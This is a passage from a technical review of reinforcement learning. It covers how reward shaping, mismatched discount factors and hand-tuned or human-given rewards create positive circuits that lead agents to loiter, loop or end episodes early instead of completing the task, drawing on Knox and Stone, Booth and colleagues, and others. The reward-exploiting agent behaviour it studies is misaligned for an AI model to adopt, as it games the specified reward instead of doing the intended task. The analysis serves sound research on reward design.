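If the attempt ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and it depends on where the agent ended up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first adds 1,000γ and entering the second adds 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first, even though its reward is lower, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential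 to zero at the state where an attempt stops.

A low γ can hide a violation of this rule, just as it hid the walking robot's distant fall. A designer who tested only long attempts at γ = 0.9 would have no reason to suspect an error.

Researchers disagree about what the final potential should be when a time limit cuts off an attempt. Grześ sets it to zero in this case too, as do Müller and Kudenko in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential. The right choice depends on how the learner handles the cut-off. If it treats the cut-off as a real end, the potential has to be zero. If it adds the estimated value of continuing, as Knox recommends, that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the potential added at the last step. Setting the potential to zero would then introduce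 an error.

The rule has a side effect during training. When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, any step that ends the attempt raises the potential to zero, even if the agent dies. On a maze with lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents died in 53% of early training attempts with straight-line shaping and in 23% without shaping. Dying was still not optimal, because shaping adds the same total to an attempt whether the agent dies or succeeds, provided that the shaping and the agent use the same discount.

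### What is left when the discounts differ

Let γ′ be the discount in the shaping formula and γ the learner's. The shaping reward then splits into two parts:

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping for this learner, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The rest is a per-step reward of (γ′ − γ) times the next state's potential. If γ′ is larger than γ, this extra term rewards the agent for being in high-potential states. If γ′ is smaller, it rewards the agent for being in low-potential states, which the designer wanted it to leave.

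For a learner with γ below 1, the leftover adds up to

(γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ) × the average potential

where the average runs over all future states, weighted by the discount, and the potential counts as zero after the attempt ends. The leftover changes the preference between two policies when the factor in front, times the difference between their average potentials, outweighs the difference between their task returns. The factor takes these values:

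| Discount in the shaping (γ′) | Learner at 0.9 | Learner at 0.99 | Learner at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −9 | −99 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 | −9 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the learner's gamma without changing the shaping is much riskier than lowering it. The factor never exceeds 1 when the learner's gamma is lower than the shaping's, but it has no upper limit when the learner's gamma is higher.

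### Standing still for a reward

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the shaping uses γ′ = 0.99, and someone sets the learner's discount to 1. An agent that stands still indefinitely at distance 10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. As with undiscounted loitering, the total eventually exceeds any finite goal bonus. A per-step penalty can prevent this, but only if it exceeds 0.01 times the distance. A penalty of 0.2 is enough at distance 10 but too small at distance 50, where the shaping reward for standing still is 0.5 per step.

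Other learner discounts produce other failures. Put the agent at distance 10, next to a ledge where a fall ends the attempt without a penalty. It moves one unit per step, and the shaping keeps γ′ = 0.99. The shaping alone is then worth:

| Learner's γ | Stand still forever | Step off the ledge | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 10 | 10.4 |
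| 1 | no limit | 10 | 10.45 |

When both discounts are 0.99, the three options tie, so the task's own reward determines the optimal policy, as the theorem guarantees. With a goal bonus of 5, the optimal policy at γ = 0.99 is to walk to the goal. At γ = 0.9, the discounted bonus adds only 1.9 to the return from walking, for a total of 8.8, so the optimal policy is to step off the ledge. At γ = 0.999, the optimal policy is to stand still unless the bonus exceeds about 90.

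The zero point of the potential also matters. When the discounts match, adding 100 to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change the optimal policy. But with γ′ = 0.99 and a learner whose discount is 1, the same change reverses the failure. Standing still at distance 10 now earns −0.9 per step. Without the bonus, stepping off the ledge returns 8.55 more than walking to the goal, so the agent jumps unless the bonus exceeds 8.55.

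A change of control rate can cause the same mismatch. An engineer who goes from 50 to 200 decisions per second and correctly raises the learner's gamma from 0.99 to 0.9975 may overlook a 0.99 in the shaping code. Standing still forever at distance 10 would then be worth about 40 instead of 10. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), on reward models for robot manipulation, shows that as time steps shrink, the shaping per second approaches the potential's rate of change minus λΦ, where λ is the discount rate per second. If the shaping uses a different rate λ′, an extra (λ − λ′)Φ per second remains, or about 15 per second for the robot at distance 10.

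### The progress reward

Many designers leave gamma out and reward progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which amounts to γ′ = 1. This is exact for an undiscounted learner. For a learner at 0.99, a step forward adds 1 and a step back on the next move subtracts only 0.99 because it comes later, so the round trip gains 0.01. However, pacing forever gains only about 0.5 in total, while walking ten steps toward the goal gains 9.6. The total progress reward can never exceed the gap between the highest reachable potential and the starting potential, so it cannot produce the endless gain in the bicycle example.

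The progress reward can still distort the agent's choices if the designer gives it a large weight. Suppose the agent has to fetch something ten steps farther from the goal and come back. At γ = 0.99, the progress reward for the round trip adds up to −0.9, because the losses come before the gains. A bonus above about 1.1 on its return makes up for that. If the designer multiplies the progress reward by 100, the total becomes −91, and even a bonus of 100, worth 83 when discounted, is too small to offset it. If the shaping used the same discount as the agent, no weight could change the optimal policy.

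Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, deliberately used this mismatch. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, with a discount of 0.99 in the learning algorithm and 1 in the shaping. They acknowledge that this "technically sacrificed" the guarantee. They report much faster and more stable training but give no figures for the comparison. They say their experience matches that of Grzes and Kudenko (2009), who studied how the discount affects the size and sign of shaping rewards, in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

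Müller and Kudenko derive that, with a positive potential and γ below 1, the shaping reward is negative for any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. For a humanoid that is almost upright, with a potential near 1, the threshold at γ = 0.99 is about 0.01. Jeon and colleagues' robot acts 100 times a second, so many real improvements in posture from one step to the next are probably smaller than that. The theorem still holds because later rewards make up the difference, but early in training the agent is penalized for improving.

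Losing the guarantee mattered little for the reward Jeon and colleagues used. The leftover is 0.01 times the potential, and their potentials for orientation, height and joint positions add up to at most 6, so it can reach 0.06 per step, compared with up to 15 for following the commanded velocity. When they used the same three terms as direct rewards, with separately tuned weights, those terms could contribute up to 11 per step. The robot's average height was 0.596 meters with the direct rewards and 0.639 with the potential-based version, against a target of 0.60. When they varied the weights from a tenth to ten times the tuned value, performance changed far less in the potential-based version.

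### Recent practice

Recent papers mostly either use the same discount for shaping and learning or state openly that they don't guarantee an unchanged optimal policy. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) ties the classical guarantee to the discounted difference of a potential that stays fixed during training. *Event2Reward* (2026), which turns a robot's estimated progress on a task into rewards, uses the learner's gamma in the shaping term and sets the potential to zero at final states. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a plain improvement reward does not cancel exactly under discounting, and suggests using a single final reward or the discounted formula instead. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that nothing enforces the discount correction in rewards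 written by language models, so it does not claim that they preserve the optimal policy.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar come closest to testing a mismatch, though they kept both discounts at 0.99. In a maze without lava, 3 of 10 agents that had a narrow field of view and were shaped by shortest-path distance never learned. In those runs, attempts that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while attempts that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. A learner with γ = 1 would therefore rank running out of time above reaching the goal, as the formula for the leftover predicts.

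This reversal may not have caused the failures, because the learner itself discounted at 0.99. To find out, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, so that standing still brought the agent a small penalty instead of a reward. Two of 10 runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspect that an agent with a narrow view cannot estimate the shaped values well, or that automatic rescaling of the rewards interferes, but tested neither explanation.

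## Has a reward that worked at a low discount been seen to fail at a high one?

Yes. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, took 19 rewards that had taught an agent a task at γ = 0 and reused them at higher values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance. However, these rewards were learned from human feedback, not written as formulas. People watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it, and software learned to predict their key presses.

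Part of the result also applies to hand-written rewards. Once the software has learned its predictions, they form a reward function that assigns a number to every action in every state. If those numbers allow a positive circuit, repeating it yields as much reward as it would if an engineer had written them. The trainers' habits apply less well, because someone who reacts to one move at a time can't easily see what the reactions add up to, whereas an engineer can calculate the totals, add a penalty per step and revise the numbers between training runs.

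### Nineteen rewards at fifteen discounts

The trainers had used TAMER, an earlier system by Knox and Stone. It counts each key press as 1 or −1, spreads it over the last few steps because people react late, and fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, which amounts to learning at γ = 0.

The task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone froze each trainer's reward model and ran a conventional learning algorithm on it at 15 values of γ between 0 and 1. Each run lasted 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended at the goal or after 400 steps. They measured task performance as the time to the goal, averaged over the last 500 attempts.

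Performance fell as γ rose. In the scored attempts, the car reached the goal with only one of the 19 models at γ = 0.99 and with none at γ = 1.

Meanwhile, under all 19 models, the agents collected more reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of the models, every discount that led to the worst performance also yielded more reward than any discount that led to better performance. The other three broke this pattern by 15% or less. The agents had therefore learned to collect reward, but the reward no longer matched the task. At γ = 1 they performed well early in training, for varying lengths of time, then quickly got worse until they stopped reaching the goal. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and all five were repeating a circuit.

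Knox and Stone are confident that the outcomes at discount factors of 0 and 1 don't depend on their algorithm. Between those values, another algorithm might have found policies with higher returns, so the exact γ at which each model starts to fail could be different.

They also warn that the trainers had probably adapted to an agent that considered only the next reward, and might have pressed the keys differently for another agent. This adaptation is a bias to remove when studying how people teach, but it is the subject of interest when studying hand-tuned rewards, because an engineer who tunes weights at one γ has also adapted to an agent with that γ.

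### Trainers who could adapt

In a second experiment, Knox and Stone recruited people online to train agents and randomly assigned each trainer one of five discounts for the agent to use during training. The agent was a simulated robot in a 30-state grid world. It needed at least 19 moves to reach the goal and made one move about every 0.8 seconds. Its planner updated its values about 40 times per move, so the robot behaved almost optimally for its current reward model. Each session ended after the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

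| γ | Trainers | Robot reached the goal all five times | Reward models without a positive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 7 | no test reported | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The success counts in the table follow from the published significance tests. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare full success at γ = 0 with that at three other discounts. The difference was clear at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), weaker at 0.9 (p = 0.0325) and not significant at 0.7 (p = 0.4444). With seven to ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect at 0.7.

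The trainers did change how they taught. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. In each group, the trainers whose robots never reached the goal had given a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any trainer whose robot did reach it. The ratio above which training failed was lower at higher γ.

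Despite this adaptation, 35 of the 42 reward models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. The seven without one all came from the groups with γ of 0.7 or higher, so all ten models from the γ = 0 group contained one, even though all ten robots had reached the goal every time. At γ = 1, an optimal agent with any of those ten rewards would never go to the goal.

### Why praise keeps an agent from the goal

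Knox and Stone blame the failure on the combination of people giving more reward than punishment and the task ending at the goal. The evidence that people give more reward is strong. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave reward more often than punishment during the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performs worst. In their own earlier data from Tetris and mountain car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the remaining one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

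People may not intend their rewards to be added up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* examines whether teachers expect a learner to maximize total reward or to treat each reward as a comment on the action it has just taken. Two experiments with a virtual animal-training task supported the second account. An agent at γ = 0 uses rewards in roughly that way, since it picks the action with the most approval. An agent at γ = 1 adds up the approvals, so a long detour with many approved steps can score higher than a short route.

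Because reaching the goal stops all further reward, this surplus of praise makes an agent loiter just as a per-step bonus does. Knox and Stone give an example at γ = 0.99, with a circuit that pays 0.5 per step on average. Its return is

0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

The 2012 paper prints this sum as 100, although the surrounding sentence correctly gives a return of about 50. At γ = 0.9 the same circuit is worth 5, and at γ = 0 one step of it is worth 0.5.

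Each key press counts as 1, so the trainer would need to press the reward key about 50 times for the single move into the goal to make entering it worthwhile.

Earlier researchers had avoided the problem, apparently without noticing it. Knox and Stone looked up the discounts used in previous work on learning from human reward and found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, plus 0 for TAMER. For three of the publications, they had to write to the researchers to get the values. One project had used 0.99, but its time steps were 5 milliseconds long, so a reward one second ahead kept only 13% of its weight.

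A designer could remove every positive circuit by making all rewards negative. Knox and Stone reject this for human trainers because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. If the task can also end in failure, an agent that receives only negative rewards may try to fail as quickly as possible, like the car that crashed to escape its step penalties.

### When the goal leads back to the start

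If the trouble comes from the task's ending, removing the ending should help. Knox and Stone tested this in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) and in a longer article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, in which the robot returns to the start after entering the goal, so it doesn't lose later rewards by getting there. Adding the same constant to every reward also no longer changes the optimal policy.

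Making the grid-world task endless largely removed the effect of γ. The robot reached the goal all five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. Success rates were similar at every discount below 1. Knox and Stone describe the 0.99 group as the first known success in training a far-sighted agent with live human reward. Only the drop at γ = 1 came close to statistical significance (p = 0.057 against 0.99), and some drop was expected in an endless task without discounting.

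(The two papers also restate how many of the original 42 reward models contained a positive circuit. The 2013 paper puts the share at 66.7%, which in the original was the share of trainers who gave mostly reward. The article's preview has 86.6%, but its results section has the correct 35 of 42.)

The robots trained at γ = 0.99 also learned more about the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of robots that had reached the goal five times, nine of the 19 trained at 0.99 still found the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at lower discounts. A drawback of a low γ is therefore that the agent learns which moves to make but little about the goal they are meant to reach.

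Performance at high discount factors didn't recover as fully in mountain car. Knox and Stone tested the same 19 reward models in a continuing version of the task, and performance was better than in the original version at every γ from 0.3 up. At 0.99, the car reached the goal about 153 steps sooner on average. But performance peaked at γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

They suspect the learning algorithm used for mountain car. Like many algorithms for large problems, it mostly updates its estimates for states near the agent's current position. All estimates start at zero and most rewards are positive, so familiar states soon look better than unexplored ones, and the agent stays among them. A grid experiment at γ = 0.99 supports this explanation. The robot needed a median of 70 moves to reach the goal for the first time with a planner that updated every state equally, and 250 with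 one that favored nearby states.

Another experiment suggests that an agent with a bad reward can sometimes do better with a weaker planner. Knox and Stone added a failure state to the grid, closer to the start than the goal, and kept γ at 0.99. In the version that ended at the goal or at the failure state, robots with the planner that favored nearby states reached the goal ten times more often than robots with the better planner (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, improving an agent's learning algorithm without changing the reward or γ could make the agent perform worse at its task.

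They advise human trainers who might want to teach an agent to reach a goal to use a low γ or present the task to the agent as continuing. For current applications, they recommend the low γ. They also caution that other keys, instructions, algorithms or tasks might give different results, and the 2012 paper says that more analysis is needed before anyone can call γ = 0 ideal.

### Formulas that pay by the step

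Positive circuits can also arise without a human trainer. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines agents that learn by copying an expert. A second network, the discriminator, scores how closely each action resembles the expert's, and a formula converts that score into a reward. One common formula always gives a positive reward. The paper considers an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward R for each expert action and zero for any other, and shows that an agent can gain reward by alternating between expert and non-expert actions to prolong the attempt.

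The gain from alternating depends on γ. Alternating forever, starting with an expert action, returns R/(1 − γ²), while finishing in m more expert steps returns R(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ). Alternating is better when the expert's route has at most seven steps left at γ = 0.9, and at most 69 at γ = 0.99. This calculation assumes an idealized discriminator, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often real agents follow it.

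Tractography reconstructs nerve pathways from MRI scans by tracing lines through the brain's white matter in short steps. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) used a hand-written reward to train agents to do the tracing. The reward for each step is high when the step lines up with the local fiber direction and with the previous step. The line ends when it leaves the white matter, turns too sharply or gets too long. A longer line therefore collects more reward, whether or not it follows a real pathway.

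For each algorithm, Théberge and colleagues searched for the γ and other settings that gave the highest share of lines connecting the right regions. For most agents the best γ was between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. They kept the reward and looked for a γ to suit it, which is the reverse of the usual order.

They offer a hypothesis for the low values. An agent that is about to leave the white matter can turn around and trace back, which prolongs the line. While it turns, its steps no longer line up with the fibers, so it loses reward for a while and makes up the loss later. A low γ shrinks the later gain, which may then be too small to outweigh the loss.

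To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose turning back takes six steps with no reward, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely, while leaving the white matter gives a single reward of 1. Turning back is then worth γ⁶/(1 − γ), which exceeds the value of leaving when γ is above about 0.78. It is worth 0.03 at γ = 0.5 and nearly 15 at γ = 0.95.

The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. An earlier study by the same group suggested that a higher γ generally led to more valid connections. Théberge and colleagues point out that the study compared γ values for only one algorithm, used a different search method and tried no γ below 0.85. A low γ might also have performed better for reasons unrelated to looping, such as easier learning.

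The group's later paper, *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (Levesque, Théberge and colleagues, 2025), also pairs different rewards with different discounts. It compares the old reward, at a γ of 0.75, with a newer one, at 0.95, that adds a bonus of 10 at the end of a line if a separate network classifies the line as anatomically plausible. The paper doesn't explain the difference in γ, but the higher value would suit a bonus that arrives at the end, because a bonus 50 steps away keeps about 8% of its value at 0.95 and almost none at 0.75.

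Testing the looping hypothesis would require keeping the old reward, varying only γ and counting the loops. Booth and colleagues made a similar comparison using the rewards that experts wrote for the game about hunger and thirst, but they measured task performance rather than loops.

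## How much does a hand-tuned reward depend on the discount it was tuned at?

The dependence was strong in the one small game where researchers have measured it on a large scale. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions at three discount factors, and a reward's success at one discount barely predicted its success at another. However, their scores combine two effects. A new discount can change which policy is optimal, or it can leave the optimal policy unchanged but make it harder to learn. Several of the largest differences in their data come from slow learning alone.

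### Thousands of rewards at three discounts

The game is Hungry Thirsty, from the study of 30 experts described earlier. Food lies in one corner of a small walled grid and water in another. At each of 200 steps the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. An agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

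A reward function for this game has four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously favor staying at the water. For each remaining reward function, they trained ten agents at each of γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state and updates one entry after each step. An agent's score is its total on the task metric over all 2,000 training attempts, so an agent that learns slowly scores badly even if its final policy is good.

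To say what it means for a reward to suit only some settings, Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it beats a rival on the training data and loses to it on new data. They call an algorithm, its settings and an environment without its reward a learning context. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

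M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is a wider range of contexts and M is the expected task metric of the policies learned in them. Gamma is one part of the context. Under this definition, a reward that wins at γ = 0.99 and loses on average over many discounts is overfit to 0.99.

To see how common such reversals are, they ranked all 5,196 rewards by score in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

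| Settings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | about 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | about 56% |

A coin flip would get 50%. The last row shows that changing the learning rate scrambled the ranking about as thoroughly as changing γ did. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves an estimate, and it doesn't affect which policy is optimal. Low correlations therefore show that rewards suit particular training settings, but they don't show that changing γ turned the reward into a different task. Chance also lowers the correlations, since each score averages only ten agents. A second batch of agents at the same γ would show by how much, but Booth and colleagues report no such check.

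Whatever causes this dependence, a researcher who tunes a reward at γ = 0.99 and then plots performance against γ is likely to find that 0.99 works best, even if 0.99 has no advantage of its own. Booth and colleagues raise the same worry about ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helped. If the designer tuned the reward with the component in place, removing that component may lower performance even if it doesn't improve the algorithm.

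### Did the task change, or did the learner fail?

The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gave one of the widest gaps between discounts. Booth and colleagues retested it with 1,000 agents per discount. The true mean score had a 90% probability of lying between 4,965 and 20,234 at γ = 0.99, and between 86,653 and 101,922 at γ = 0.8. The midpoints correspond to avoiding hunger on about 6 of the 200 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99 and about 47 at γ = 0.8.

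If the higher discount moved the optimal policy away from eating, even a perfect learner would have scored badly. If the optimal policy stayed the same, the agents failed to find it in 2,000 attempts. Value iteration can distinguish these cases because it computes an optimal policy directly from the rules of the game, without trial and error, so a bad result can't be due to slow learning. Booth and colleagues ran this test on the rewards that experts submitted but not on the 5,196. For this reward, we can answer the question with a little algebra.

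The agent receives −1 on every step when it is hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. After a successful meal, it receives 0.1 with probability 0.9, if it is still not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. The average is −0.01, so a meal is worth 0.99 more than a hungry step. Every attempt lasts exactly 200 steps, so the agent can't avoid the −1 per step by ending early. Its expected return is therefore a constant plus 0.99 times the discounted number of meals, and the task metric is the number of meals.

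To eat many meals, whether early or late, an agent should drink when it is thirsty and otherwise take the shortest route to the food. Waiting never helps, so this policy is optimal at discount factors of both 0.8 and 0.99, but the agents failed to learn it at 0.99.

A probable reason is the size of the values the agents had to learn. Going hungry forever has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If all estimates start near zero and fall together, each correction closes a share α(1 − γ) of the remaining gap, where α is the learning rate, 0.05 in this experiment. That is 1% per correction at γ = 0.8 and 0.05% at γ = 0.99. A 4 × 4 grid has 384 combinations of state and action, so 400,000 training steps allow about 1,000 corrections for each. At γ = 0.8 the estimates converge well before training ends, but at γ = 0.99 they have covered only about 40% of the distance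 by then. Until the estimates converge, whichever action the agent has tried least looks best, so it wanders around instead of eating.

The same algebra covers any reward with equal values for the two hungry states, as long as a meal pays more than going hungry. For all such rewards the optimal policy is the right one at every discount above 0. If the explanation is correct, learning at 0.99 should get worse as the penalty for hunger grows relative to the gain from a meal. The mean scores that Booth and colleagues obtained from 1,000 agents each fit that prediction:

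| Reward | Hunger penalty ÷ gain from a meal | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at a lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 0.09 | 98,000 | 101,000 (0.5) |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 0.53 | 60,000 | 99,000 (0.5) |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1] | 0.85 | 22,000 | 96,000 (0.8) |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 1.01 | 13,000 | 94,000 (0.8) |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 1.12 | 9,000 | 96,000 (0.5) |
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | 1.67 | 5,000 | 93,000 (0.5) |

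All six rewards describe the same task. Their scores are about equal at the lower discounts but differ by a factor of nearly 20 at 0.99.

In other rewards the optimal policy really does move. At γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] ranked second among all 5,196. Its mean score was about 99,000 at 0.99, 82,000 at 0.8 and 10,000 at 0.5. Under this reward a thirsty agent loses 0.05 per step. If it drinks, it loses 0.1 per step on the way to the food, and only then does it collect an average of 0.55 per meal. Drinking is thus an investment, and with the food d moves from the water it pays off only if

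0.6 × γ(0.9γ)ᵈ > 0.05 × (1 − (0.9γ)ᵈ⁺¹)

The left side stands for the meals and the right side for the extra loss on the way, with a common factor removed. The powers of 0.9 account for the risk of becoming thirsty again. In a 4 × 4 grid, the distance is 3 moves in the easiest layout, where the switch point is about 0.57, and 9 moves in the hardest, where it is about 0.85. At γ = 0.5, the optimal agent stays thirsty forever in every layout. At 0.8 it drinks in the easiest layouts but not in the hardest, and at 0.99 it drinks in every layout. The scores follow the same order.

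Booth and colleagues retested six rewards with especially large gaps between discounts. Four of them have equal values for the two hungry states, so slow learning fully explains their gaps. But at most 729 of the 5,196 rewards in the full set have equal values for those states. To find out whether slow learning explains the gaps for the rest, someone would have to run value iteration at each discount.

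Their data also contain a reward that hardly depends on γ. The best reward at 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the first row of the table. Retested at 0.5, it did as well as the reward that had ranked first there. At 0.8 it averaged 107,000, compared with 88,000 for the reward that had ranked first at that discount. Its optimal policy is the same at every discount, and its penalty is small enough for the agent to learn at all three. A designer who tuned at 0.99 and happened to choose this reward would not have noticed any dependence on γ.

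### What the experts' rewards add

The 5,196 rewards came from a grid of numbers, and nobody would write most of them. The 30 experts wrote theirs by hand, and each submitted a reward with an algorithm and its settings, including γ. Booth and colleagues ran value iteration on each submission with the expert's own γ, and counted a reward as valid if the resulting policy did as well on the task metric as the policy for the plain task reward.

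Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid with them in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. One expert submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which works when the food is close. When the food is far away, an optimal agent instead collects 0.5 at every step for being hungry but not thirsty. Booth and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to experts ranking situations without adding up the rewards, which, as noted earlier, 83% of them did.

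Since the test used each expert's own γ, the 53% applies to pairs of reward and discount. Changing γ might make some invalid rewards valid and some valid ones invalid. The test is also less reliable at low γ because it stops when its estimates change by less than 0.01. In the hardest layout, an agent that gets thirsty at the food is 20 steps from its next meal. At γ = 0.8, that meal is worth only about 0.01, so a correct reward could fail the test.

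Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They retrained agents with every reward each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted an expert as having overfit if a rejected reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points under any of the three algorithms. By this criterion, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit. One had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms, then submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

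This criterion is easy to meet. Over the 5,000 training attempts, 20,000 points amount to four steps per attempt, and an expert with three rejected rewards had nine chances to satisfy it. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24 experts (46%). All three algorithms ran at γ = 0.99, so neither figure measures overfitting to a discount. The evidence on γ from this game comes from the grid of 5,196 rewards. The game is a single small domain with an unusually clear task metric.

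### Three rewards and five discounts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) later tested combinations of rewards and discounts on a quite different task. Its agents were trained to steer a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits. In each round, the genetic algorithm tests variants of its best string so far and replaces it with a variant that matches at least as many bits of the hidden string, if it finds one. The agent sees how many bits match and chooses a number λ, and the genetic algorithm then tests about 2λ variants in that round. The task metric is the total number of tests until the genetic algorithm finds the string, so lower is better.

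They compared three rewards. The naive reward is the number of bits gained in a round minus the number of tests. The scaled reward is the naive reward divided by n. The shifted reward is the naive reward plus a negative constant, which a formula computes from a sample of early rewards. They tuned the formula's multiplier in a few trials at γ = 0.99.

The table gives results for n = 100 with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a form of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network instead of a lookup table. The main figure is the number of tests per bit under the best policy found. The figure in brackets measures how far the agent lagged behind a theory-derived policy over all of training, and lower values indicate faster, more stable learning. The theory-derived policy needs 5.93 tests per bit, and the best known policy needs 5.31.

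| γ | Naive | Scaled | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 (4.39) | 6.71 (4.39) | 6.72 (4.39) |
| 0.99 | 6.44 (4.32) | 5.84 (3.64) | 5.44 (0.34) |
| 0.995 | 5.86 (2.10) | 5.76 (1.83) | 5.53 (3.02) |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 (0.92) | 5.40 (1.04) | 5.61 (4.22) |
| 1 | 5.50 (0.99) | 5.40 (1.28) | 5.63 (4.26) |

The naive and scaled rewards do best with almost no discounting. The shifted reward does best at 0.99, the discount at which its designers tuned it, and training gets much worse even at 0.995. Comparing the rewards only at 0.99 would make the shifted one look far better than the others, while comparing them only at γ = 1 would make it look like a mistake.

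Both causes seem to be at work here too. Dividing a reward by n can't change the optimal policy at any discount, so the gap between the naive and scaled rewards at 0.99 comes entirely from learning. The naive reward probably does poorly at 0.99 more because discounting changes the optimal policy. With γ = 1, its return is the number of bits gained minus the number of tests. Every finished run gains all the missing bits, so maximizing the return means minimizing the number of tests, which is the task.

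With γ = 0.99, an agent that always picks λ = 1 uses about two tests per round, so its total discounted penalty for tests is at most 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, however long the search takes. The theory-derived policy needs about 590 tests in roughly 150 rounds. Two tests per round add 156 to its penalty, and the other 290 keep at least 22% of their weight, which adds at least 64. Its discounted penalty is therefore at least 220, although it uses fewer tests in total. The credit for matched bits is small and probably doesn't change which policy scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents trained on the naive reward got stuck choosing λ = 1 everywhere. They attribute the failures at 0.99 to an effective horizon of 100 steps in a task that takes longer, which is nearly the same explanation.

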